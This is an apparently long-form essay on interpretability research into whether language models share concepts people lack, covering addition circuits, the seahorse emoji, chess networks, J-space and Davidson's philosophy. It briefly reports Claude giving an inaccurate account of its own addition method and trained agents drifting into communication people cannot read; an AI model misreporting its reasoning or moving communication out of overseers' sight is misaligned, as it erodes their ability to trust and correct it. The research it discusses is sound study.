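The researchers converted the output of each attention head into the words it most resembled. Some heads produced the name of the task, such as "cities", in English and Chinese, for a question about the capital of Japan, and "opposite" or "reverse" for opposites. On average, 73 percent of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it. The researchers then took the heads' average activity from prompts that worked and patched it, at increased strength, into prompts that had failed. With this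 change, the model got some of the answers right.

In one failure, the prompt paired Siri with its maker, Apple, and the missile Hwasong-6 with its maker, North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America" instead of Dodge. Many people would hesitate over that prompt too, since North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. In prompts with such ambiguous examples, the heads for "country" were more active and those for "producer" were less active.

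Here "shared" means that different prompts use the same heads within one model. Yang and colleagues found heads of this kind in models from three families, but they did not test whether two models fail on the same prompt for the same reason. Their method also counts a head only if its output matches a list of English words for the task. It would therefore miss a head that represented the task in a way no word describes, which is the case that matters most for a non-human concept. They acknowledge this limit.

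In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two larger open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote each of 500 exam questions in six ways, such as adding irrelevant information or rearranging a sentence. Qwen gave wrong answers to 8.1 percent of the rewrites of questions it had originally answered correctly, and Gemma to 7.2 percent.

Three measurements predicted most of these errors: how far the right answer had been ahead of the others in the original question, how much the rewrite changed the model's state at a certain layer, and how much that change grew over the next few layers. A score based on these measurements ranked a rewrite that caused an error as riskier than one that didn't 95 percent of the time in Qwen and 91 percent in Gemma. A score fitted to one model also worked well on the other. The same questions tended to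 be fragile in both models, with a correlation of 0.44.

The researchers then replaced Qwen's state at the end of a rewritten question with its state at the end of the original question, at layer 54 of 64. This corrected 81 percent of the errors. In a smaller test, moving the state halfway towards the original corrected 51 percent. Random changes of the same size corrected under 3 percent, so the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

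Hu and colleagues say they have not shown a common mechanism, although this looks like one. The same set of measurements predicts errors in both models. But the correction for each question comes from that question's original wording, and the comparable experiment on Gemma, at an earlier layer, corrected only 4 of 24 errors.

The errors also don't look like the result of misunderstood concepts. A model that misunderstood a concept should make the same mistake whatever order the answer options are in. A later experiment on Qwen tested four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one and none did so in all four.

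### How models add

Addition is a better place to look for something that models share and people don't, because researchers have found similar methods for it in several models and tested them by intervention. The small network that learned sums wrapping around at 113 represented numbers as positions on circles, and models trained on ordinary text do something similar.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. They converted its internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. For 15 + 93, most layers favoured numbers close to 108, one favoured even numbers, and others favoured numbers with the right remainder when divided by 5 or 10. These preferences identify 108 only in combination.

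The patterns came from the model's earlier training on text. When the researchers trained the same network on sums alone, starting from random weights, the patterns did not form and the network was less accurate. When they gave it the number representations of a model already trained on text, it reached perfect accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the representation more exactly in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each number from 0 to 99 has a position on each of four circles and on a line. As the numbers count upwards, the position goes once around the first circle every 2 numbers, and once around the others every 5, 10 and 100. The position on the line represents the number's size.

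To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36 + 59, the circle with ten steps puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with two steps, the angles add up to the position of odd numbers, and on the one with five steps, to the position of multiples of 5. On the circle with 100 steps, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. As in the small network, one circle isn't enough on its own, because 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees from 95 on this circle.

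A simple way to combine the four circles is to score each possible answer *c* on each circle as cos(360° × (95 − *c*)/*T*), where *T* is the number of steps in that circle, and then add the scores.

| Possible answer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

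The right answer, 95, gets the top score of 4, and its neighbours score far lower. 195 also scores 4, but it is far from 95 on the line. The next highest scores belong to 85 and 105, which differ from 95 only on the largest circle. Real models don't weight the circles equally, but the calculation suggests that a model using this method should often be wrong by exactly 10.

Older models made this kind of mistake. In slides for a talk on their paper, Zhou and colleagues reported the share of wrong sums that were off by a multiple of 10: 73 percent for Phi-2, 87 percent for PaLM-2, 93 percent for GPT-J, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If wrong answers were spread evenly, the share would be about 10 percent. This is a rare case of an error shared by models from different companies that fits a mechanism researchers have found inside some of them.

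People also get sums wrong by 10, though. Someone who adds 58 and 67 and forgets to carry the one gets 115 instead of 125. When a sum involves no carrying, such as 42 + 35, a person adding column by column is not especially likely to answer 67 or 87, but a model that has blurred the largest circle could still make either error. Sorting the models' errors by whether the sum needed a carry would therefore help distinguish human-like mistakes from those that come from the circles.

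### How well the method is established

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether the models use the circles. They gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced its state for that number with one calculated for the original number from only the circles and the line. This was about 86 percent as effective at restoring the original answer as copying in the full original state. A state calculated from a curve with the same number of terms but no circles was only 37 percent as effective.

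They also followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together at the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 produce the position of the result, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not find the step that combines the two positions, and only suppose that the model uses a trigonometric formula. The missing step matters because small networks that represent numbers on circles can still combine them in different ways. Other researchers have argued that models add using a collection of separate rules of thumb rather than a single method.

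The three models are also less independent than they seem. GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the same dataset, so their results count for less than two separate findings. Llama 3.1 was trained on different text, but the position of the result affected its answer less. Models that split numbers into single digits must need extra steps, whatever method they use.

The best evidence from a commercial model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach and people describe in writing. The model seems to have learned to explain addition from those descriptions, and to have separately learned to add using whatever method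 improved its predictions.

People also often give explanations that don't match the methods they used. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what led them to a judgement and give a plausible reason instead. So Claude's wrong account of its method is not in itself a sign of a non-human mind.

The model's method of addition is a better candidate for an understanding that differs from ours, since hardly anyone adds by combining an estimate with several remainders, but every part of it is familiar. People estimate sums, and they know that an odd number plus an even number is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits also work like circles, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The last digit, for example, returns to 0 every ten numbers. The model also has circles with periods of 2 and 5, which both divide 10,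 so the circles probably reflect how people write numbers.

Models that add this way therefore share an unusual method, but it doesn't follow that they have a different concept of addition. They use the method to compute the same sums that people compute, and a person can learn what the circles do in a few minutes. To have a non-human concept of addition, the models would have to differ from people in what they treat as a sum or in what they infer from one.

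### The seahorse emoji

In 2025 users noticed that many models insisted there was a seahorse emoji, although none existed. When asked to show it, a model would often print a fish or a horse, apologise and try again, sometimes for many lines. Models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the mistake.

Theia Vogel, who writes about the inner workings of language models, offered an explanation that October. She converted the intermediate states of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B into words, as Zhou and colleagues did for sums. Just before the model wrote the emoji, the states seemed to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", much as they combine "fish" with "emoji" before it writes a fish emoji. But no sequence of tokens in the model's vocabulary makes a seahorse emoji, so the last step picks something close, such as a fish. Once the model has written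 the fish, the fish becomes part of its input, and the model can then detect the error.

This explanation fits the odd behaviour well, but it comes from reading the states of one model. Researchers could test it by replacing the "seahorse" part of the state with "octopus". If the explanation is right, the model should then print the octopus emoji, which does exist. To show that models from other companies fail for the same reason, the same change would have to work in them too.

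The explanation also covers only the second of two mistakes. The first is believing that the emoji exists, which people do too. Posts on Reddit and elsewhere describe clear memories of using a seahorse emoji, and some users were surprised to learn that the Unicode Consortium, which decides on new emoji, had turned down a proposal for one in 2018. The models could have picked up the belief from posts like these. They could also have generalized from the many sea animals that do have an emoji, which is a reasonable inference but the same kind of mistake as a child saying "goed" instead of "went".

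Posts from people who remember a seahorse emoji don't show how common the false memory is, because people who don't remember one have little reason to post. A fair comparison would ask models, and people who haven't heard the story, which animals on the same list have an emoji. The list should include several animals that have none and that nobody discusses online. If people and models wrongly accept the same animals at similar rates, the belief is an ordinary guess that both make. If models agree on missing animals that people rarely choose, something other than human memory would have to explain the agreement. People wouldn't share the models' second mistake, producing a fish emoji in place of a seahorse, because someone drawing a seahorse from memory doesn't draw a fish.

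## Searching for concepts that people have no word for

Models that add by moving around circles use an unusual method for a familiar concept. A concept that people lack is harder to find, because nobody knows in advance what to look for. Researchers first encountered this problem in image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into categories such as "dog" and "frog".

### Patterns in photographs that people miss

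A tiny change to the pixels in a photograph of a dog can make a classifier label it a frog, even though a person still sees a dog. Many researchers regarded this as a malfunction. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested whether the change adds a real sign of frogs that people can't see.

They altered a large set of training photos in this way and gave each one the label that the classifier now chose. Every dog became a "frog", every frog a "horse", and so on through ten categories, so all the labels would have looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photos. If the network had learned what people see in the pictures, it would have called ordinary dogs "frogs" and scored close to zero. It was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the researchers picked the false categories at random instead,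 it was right 63 percent of the time.

The patterns therefore carry information about what is in a photograph. Networks of several designs could learn from them, and the designs that learned most were also the most easily fooled by altered pictures made to fool the original classifier. This is good evidence that separately trained networks can use the same patterns, even ones that people don't consciously use. But these networks all learned from the same collection of photographs, and some of the patterns may be peculiar to it. People are also somewhat sensitive to such changes. In a 2023 study by Google researchers, people compared two subtly altered copies of a photograph and said which looked more like a cat. They chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

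Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) instead studied what a network ignores. They recorded a network's internal state at one layer for a real picture or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced almost the same state. From that layer on, the network treats the real and synthetic versions alike. If its category of dogs were the same as the human one, the synthetic version of a dog picture should look like a dog to people. But people could not recognise most of the synthetic pictures and sounds matched at late layers. Other networks also failed to recognise most of them, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people could recognise.

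The two findings are compatible, because networks can respond to the same faint signs and still differ in what they ignore. But they suggest different answers to whether networks share anything non-human. Later comparisons with brains are closer to Feather's result, since the dimensions that many image models share tend to be the ones that resemble brain activity. None of this work studied language models, for which researchers have had to use other search methods.

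### A new word for an unchanged model

One way to search for such concepts is to teach a model a new word and then ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. The researchers added an embedding for one new token and froze the rest of the model. They then trained that embedding on ordinary questions to which they had added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each question was paired with an answer of the kind the word should produce, such as a short one. Because nothing else in the model changed, the word could get its meaning only from what the model had already learned.

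They taught the model seven such words, including words for flattery and wrong answers, using about 2,100 examples each. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers.

In an informal early experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word, and its list oddly included "absence", "no" and "lack". They then put "lack" into the original request in place of the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a "lack" answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat".

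The effect carried over to a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which nobody had trained on the new word. When the researchers asked it for "lack" answers, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to the new word but that has the same effect on models.

This is a small piece of evidence for a shared non-human association. But both models come from Google, which trained Gemma 3 partly to imitate a larger model, so the association may have a single origin. The researchers also didn't ask any people for a "lack" answer, and although the phrase isn't normal English, a person might well guess that the answer should leave things out. Gemini, the more capable model, showed the larger effect, which would fit such a guess. Testing random words in place of "lack" would have been a useful control,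 because any strange request might shorten an answer.

In the main experiments, many of the odd synonyms have a simpler explanation. The researchers started each new embedding as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and the synonyms often resemble that word.

| What the new word meant | Starting word | Synonyms that Gemma gave | Share of the training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 27–57% |
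| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 1–5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 10–25% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 14–24% |

The last column shows how much of the difference between normal and training answers each synonym produced on its own. "Tiny" is probably on the list because the word for wrong answers began as a copy of "single", not because Gemma links small things with mistakes. This doesn't obviously explain "lack", though the paper describes that word's starting point only as semantically vacuous.

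In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a model from a different company. Their word for short answers worked about as well, but the model's synonyms for it were ordinary words such as "brief" and "succinct". For another word, which meant answers suitable for children, the model sometimes produced invented terms such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were garbled versions of the new word. They did not test whether any synonym worked on another model, so the evidence that these associations are shared still comes from one word and two related models.

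The method also starts from concepts that people already have. The closest thing to an exception is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to mean "more probable according to Gemini". They sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those it gave a clearly higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when it had only five examples. People have no everyday word for this quality, but one phrase can describe it. Part of it is also familiar, since 63 percent of Gemma's answers to this request were also short.

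### What chess networks know

Chess players have named the ideas of their game over centuries, which makes it easier to tell whether a network's idea is new. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six of these ideas, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In the early layers, their probes detected whether a position contained a given idea with up to 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations.

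However, if a probe fails to find a human concept, the network isn't necessarily using a non-human one. The deeper layers have to choose a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight is well placed, it may no longer need to keep that fact. Or it might still represent the fact in a form that these probes can't read.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. They report that the probes lost 10 to 20 percent of their accuracy and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, their table shows smaller losses, of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The probes were also trained on standard chess, so some of the loss may come from the probes rather than the network.

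Human ideas fade in some strong chess networks but not in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found human strategic ideas in its late layers, with scores of 0.90 to 0.92. These scores measure how often a position with the idea gets a higher value than a position without it, rather than accuracy. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82 percent.

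That result was only a check on their method. The main aim was to find ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal states that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

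where *z*⁺ is the state along the preferred line and *z*⁻ the state along a rejected one. The direction measures something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few of the network's numbers.

They searched only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed on the move, since AlphaZero had probably learned the ideas behind those moves late. Two filters then removed more than 98 percent of the candidate ideas. For the first, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on example positions for one idea and tested it on other positions for the same idea. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second kept an idea only if they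 could reconstruct its direction better from states in AlphaZero's own games than from states in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the surviving ideas. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board already being contested, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side. The grandmasters learned from the ideas without anyone naming them, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

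The study is good evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar idea from a machine through examples alone, but it is less clear how unfamiliar the ideas were. Schut and colleagues say that many of them combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. Their test of novelty also relies on how AlphaZero represents human games, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could pass as new. Another weakness is that they compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier results. In the test with an earlier version of AlphaZero, a second student studied random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. The test with grandmasters had no such control, so it can't rule out that they picked up AlphaZero's general style along with the particular ideas.

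AlphaZero is also a single system. Researchers could test whether other chess networks share these ideas by looking for them in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network built on the same principles, and then in networks of other designs.

### What would count as finding one

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose criteria for xeno-representations, the distinctions that a model uses but no human concept captures. A candidate has to meet three:

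1. Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results, even though the structure itself stays stable.

The evidence for a candidate concept is stronger if different methods find it and if a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through thousands of features will turn up some striking effects by chance.

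The paper does not report any representation that meets the criteria. All of its examples are invented, and some wouldn't qualify. The "echoid", for instance, makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a particular spelling feature, but by the paper's own account this can be described completely. A better example is a feature that responds to a broken promise in a dialogue, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these violated expectations, but that phrase might only approximate what the model is tracking.

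None of the findings from real systems meets all three criteria either. People can describe the effect of "lack", and nobody has located the internal state behind it. AlphaZero's ideas come closer, since researchers could locate them and teach them without naming them, but the grandmasters seem to have understood them. The patterns that Ilyas found may come closest. They recur, they change the network's answer, and nobody has a word for what makes the network classify a dog as a frog. But they are patterns in photographs, and would meet the criteria only if researchers also found the internal states that respond to them.

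The third criterion is the hardest to apply, because a description can fail even when the underlying concepts are familiar. For example, a sparse autoencoder might find a feature that is active for both rent arrears and knitting patterns. No single description fits, but the autoencoder may have merged two familiar concepts. Researchers can also describe a feature from the wrong point of view, as they first did with Othello-GPT's record of the board. In a fairer test, researchers would show people examples that activate the feature and examples that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. People who succeed have grasped the distinction, even if they can't put it into words.

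The criteria also don't cover whether models share a xeno-representation, which Pierucci and colleagues treat as a separate question. A xeno-representation might exist in only one model, but they suggest one way that several models could come to share one. In earlier experiments, software agents that had trained together on a common task developed ways of communicating that worked well but were hard for people to interpret. Even agents that started with human language drifted away from it when the training rewarded only success at the task. If the distinctions behind the messages changed too, the agents might end up with common concepts that no person has. This could happen among agents that one company trains together, but it wouldn't explain a concept shared by rival companies' models, which don't normally train together.

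### Why searches mostly turn up human concepts

Interpretability researchers have found many familiar concepts inside language models and hardly anything that looks foreign. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is partly a result of the methods. To train a probe, someone has to label examples with human concepts. Other methods begin with a trait that already has a name, such as flattery, and look for the direction that separates flattering answers from others. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers tend to judge those features by whether people can label them.

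Several of the studies above looked only for concepts that the researchers had chosen. Lomasov's probes could find only six chess ideas, and Yang and colleagues' search for attention heads had a similar limit. Results like these show that models have many human concepts, but they can't show what share of a model's concepts is human.

The argument removes a reason to think that models have no foreign concepts, but it isn't evidence that they do. The same paper's mathematical argument, that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions, isn't evidence either, because a model may never use the distinctions that have no description. A more informative test would measure how much of a model's behaviour its describable features account for. If researchers kept only those features and the model still answered almost as well as before, undescribed concepts would contribute little to its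 answers. A large drop in performance would show where to look for such concepts, though some of the drop would come from errors in the tool that identifies the features.

### The part of a model that words can reach

A method from Anthropic gives some idea of how much of a model's activity is tied to words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to an internal state affects what the model is likely to say, both immediately and later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. A state that points in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, though it may never do so. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states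 that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

The J-space matters a lot for reasoning. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction becomes active, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that could not use its J-space still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities.

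Yet the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's internal states. Even familiar concepts are represented mostly outside it, which suggests that the rest does not consist only of things that people have no words for. The researchers recorded the model's state for each familiar concept by asking it to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 others. Typically, only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in such a state lay inside the J-space.

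Information outside the J-space can also involve concepts people already have, such as line length. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it kept track of their length and broke them in about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared there and Claude reported it.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between knowledge that a model could state but doesn't and a xeno-representation, which the model would be unable to translate into a human concept even if it tried to report everything. A method like J-space can reveal the first kind. It can't directly detect the second, because it starts from the model's vocabulary, and it even misses many familiar concepts that take more than one token to write.

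In a test on 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers split Claude's representation of that step into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part produced the intended answer 61 percent of the time, and replacing the outside part did so 28 percent of the time. The second figure fell to 6 percent when they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space. Claude's reasoning on these questions therefore depends mostly on states tied to human words. But every middle step had a name, such as "spider" or "China", so the test could not have revealed a step without one.

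Much of Claude's routine processing does not depend on the J-space. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model handled a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. The model doesn't have to be able to talk about the processing that keeps the text in Spanish. Distinctions that people have no word for could more easily go unnoticed in this kind of processing than in reasoning in words. To connect these distinctions to the claim about shared understanding, researchers would have to find the same ones in models from different companies. They can already make that comparison with open-weight models.

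## Judging whether a concept could be beyond human understanding

If researchers found the same unfamiliar distinction in models from several companies and showed that the models relied on it, but couldn't put it into words, they would have shown that people don't understand it yet. Showing that people never could is much harder, because someone might later find a better explanation. Philosophers have long discussed this problem, mostly using examples of unknown languages and superior beings rather than AI models.

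### Three strengths of difference

A model's concepts could differ from human ones to varying degrees. A learnable concept is one that people lack but could acquire. For example, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn the boundary from colour samples. Grandmasters have also learned chess ideas from AlphaZero.

An unwieldy concept is one that people can describe only at great length. For example, a spam filter's rule for blocking emails might take up 10,000 lines of code. The code describes the rule completely, and a patient programmer could apply it to any email by hand, but nobody could tell at a glance whether an email fits the rule.

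An unreachable concept is one that no person could grasp, however it was taught. People who describe AI models as alien minds often imply that the models have such concepts, but this is the hardest claim to support. No number of failed lessons proves that a concept is unreachable, because a later lesson might still succeed and show that it is learnable.

Pierucci and colleagues' invented examples fall along a similar scale, from regularities that are easy to state once found to structures that researchers could identify only by their effects. They also point out that a new concept need not be foreign. A mermaid, for example, is a new combination of familiar parts, so anyone who knows about women and fish can understand it.

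### Davidson's argument against wholly alien concepts

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a set of concepts completely different from their own. He was responding to thinkers such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the Hopi language contains a picture of the world too different from the English one to line up with it. Yet Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The argument runs roughly as follows:

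1. Concepts go with languages. If translators can turn one language into another, the speakers share a set of concepts, so a wholly different set would require a language that nobody could translate.
2. Anyone who claims that such a language exists needs a reason to call it a language, and not just noise or movement.
3. One reason would be that the speakers are expressing beliefs and intentions. But it seems unlikely that an observer could identify such detailed beliefs without translating the words.
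4. Another reason would be that the language organises the world or experience. But people can only organise something that has parts, as they can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet but not the closet itself. A language that picks out the same parts as English must be a lot like English.
5. A third reason would be that the language fits all possible experience. That only means that what its speakers hold is true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
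6. People have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker says that it is true if and only if snow is white, which translates it.
7. A largely true but untranslatable language therefore makes no sense.

Davidson considers a possible way around this. Perhaps English speakers could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that English speakers would have to know that the Saturnians really were translating Plutonian, and their only evidence would be their own translation of Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if one AI model reported that another had a concept no human language could express.

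The sixth step is open to dispute, because a method for explaining truth in a particular language may not cover everything people understand by truth. But the first step matters most for language models. The distinctions that researchers look for inside a model are states, which they identify by what activates them and what they change, without treating them as sentences. Research on animals also shows how much people can learn without translation. Pierucci and colleagues mention sperm whales, whose calls are structured by features such as rhythm and tempo, although much of what the calls do is still unknown. Davidson could answer that structure alone doesn't make the calls a language. That may be right, but the whales, or a model, could still make distinctions that people don't make.

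Nobody needs to claim that all of a language model's concepts are beyond human understanding. Language models write English that people mostly understand, and they agree with people on many ordinary questions.

### Nagel's reply

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson's position makes reality depend on what people can think. As Edward (2009) reconstructs the dispute in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel is concerned with things that no one with roughly human mental powers could ever conceive, rather than with what people can conceive today, since someone who has never seen snow may still learn about it.

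Nagel imagines people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. Some mathematical truths are true even though these people can never understand them. Other beings could be as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people, and they might understand things that ordinary adults can't. It would be strange if humans happened to be able to understand everything that exists.

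Edward thinks this explains why Nagel's view is attractive but doesn't refute Davidson, because Nagel never addresses the link between truth and translation. He offers a different case, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child can't follow the explanation despite having every concept in it, such as "king" and "move". Superior beings might likewise state truths that translate into English but that no human could follow. Davidson could accept this, so he and Nagel disagree less than Nagel thought.

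The chess case also shows that the difference between an unwieldy concept and an unreachable one can be a matter of degree. If the child can follow a two-move checkmate but not a four-move one, the obstacle is the length of the reasoning, and notes or a computer might help. Mathematics may soon provide real cases. Pierucci and colleagues describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand AI agents worked on it, and OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. A proof could pass such a check and use only familiar mathematics, yet still be too long for anyone to take in. People would then have good reason to trust the result but, like the child with the four-move checkmate, would be unable to follow the reasoning.

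### Why partial difference survives

Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally. One language may have a word that matches no word or phrase in another, and people can notice the gap because they can translate most of the surrounding language. His argument is therefore compatible with models sharing a few concepts that people lack.

Davidson denies that such failures show that the speakers have a separate conceptual scheme. His example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, or may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" differently. An interpreter chooses the reading that makes the friend's beliefs more reasonable overall. Davidson thinks no general principle can settle whether a speaker has a different belief or a different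 concept.

The same question arises for the invented models that call a cousin's daughter a "second cousin", but follow-up questions can help answer it. Researchers could describe the family without using either term and ask how much DNA the two relatives share on average. A cousin's daughter shares about 6 percent, and a second cousin about 3 percent. A model that answers 6 percent probably understands the relationship and uses an unusual word for it. If it answers 3 percent and also gets the shared ancestors wrong, it probably misunderstands the relationship. This test would be enough to predict the model's further answers, though it wouldn't draw a strict line between concepts and beliefs.

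People also differ from one another in what they mean by common words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research that grouped 100 people by what they meant by common nouns such as "penguin" and found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings. Each speaker assumed that others shared their own meaning. A slightly unusual concept of penguins would therefore not be enough to set models apart from people, and researchers would have to show that it lies outside the range of human concepts.

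How much two thinkers can differ and still share a concept depends on what makes it the same concept. The philosopher Patrick Butlin separates what a concept refers to from the information a thinker associates with it, which he calls a conception. An expert on Leibniz has a much richer conception of him than most people do, but they can all think about the same man. A medical chatbot that has never had a headache could have a very odd conception of headaches and still share the human concept, because it uses the language of people who have had them. On this view, a model that lists fewer feelings for "grief" than people do has an unusual conception of grief, which is a much smaller difference than having a non-human concept.

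Butlin also argued, in 2021, that what a system's states represent depends on the system's function. A chatbot that diagnoses patients has to keep track of rashes to do its job, so its states can represent rashes. GPT-3's only function was to continue text, so in his view it represented only words. It correctly answered 64 percent of the questions in one trivia test, but he thinks this shows only that it had learned which sentences are likely. Companies now also train models to solve problems and write working software, which makes them more like the diagnostic chatbot. If function determines content, a model with a job that no person has done might represent something that people have never needed to keep track of.

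Butlin follows a tradition in which concepts must combine freely, so not every representation counts as a concept. For example, anyone who can think that their skin is red and that a plant is green must also be able to think that their skin is green. A state that a model uses in one narrow calculation and can't combine with anything else would not be a concept, however strange it was.

### Agreeing on every case so far

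Two systems can agree on every case anyone has checked and still have different concepts. Nelson Goodman's best-known example, from 1955, is the invented word "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a set date, say 2030, and find it green, or if they don't examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from those emeralds which concept a system has. Yet one system might expect an emerald dug up in 2031 to be green, while the other expects it to be grue, which means blue.

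Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject the concept, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue for things that people examine before 2030, and green for everything else. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which means grue for things that people examine before 2030 and bleen for everything else.

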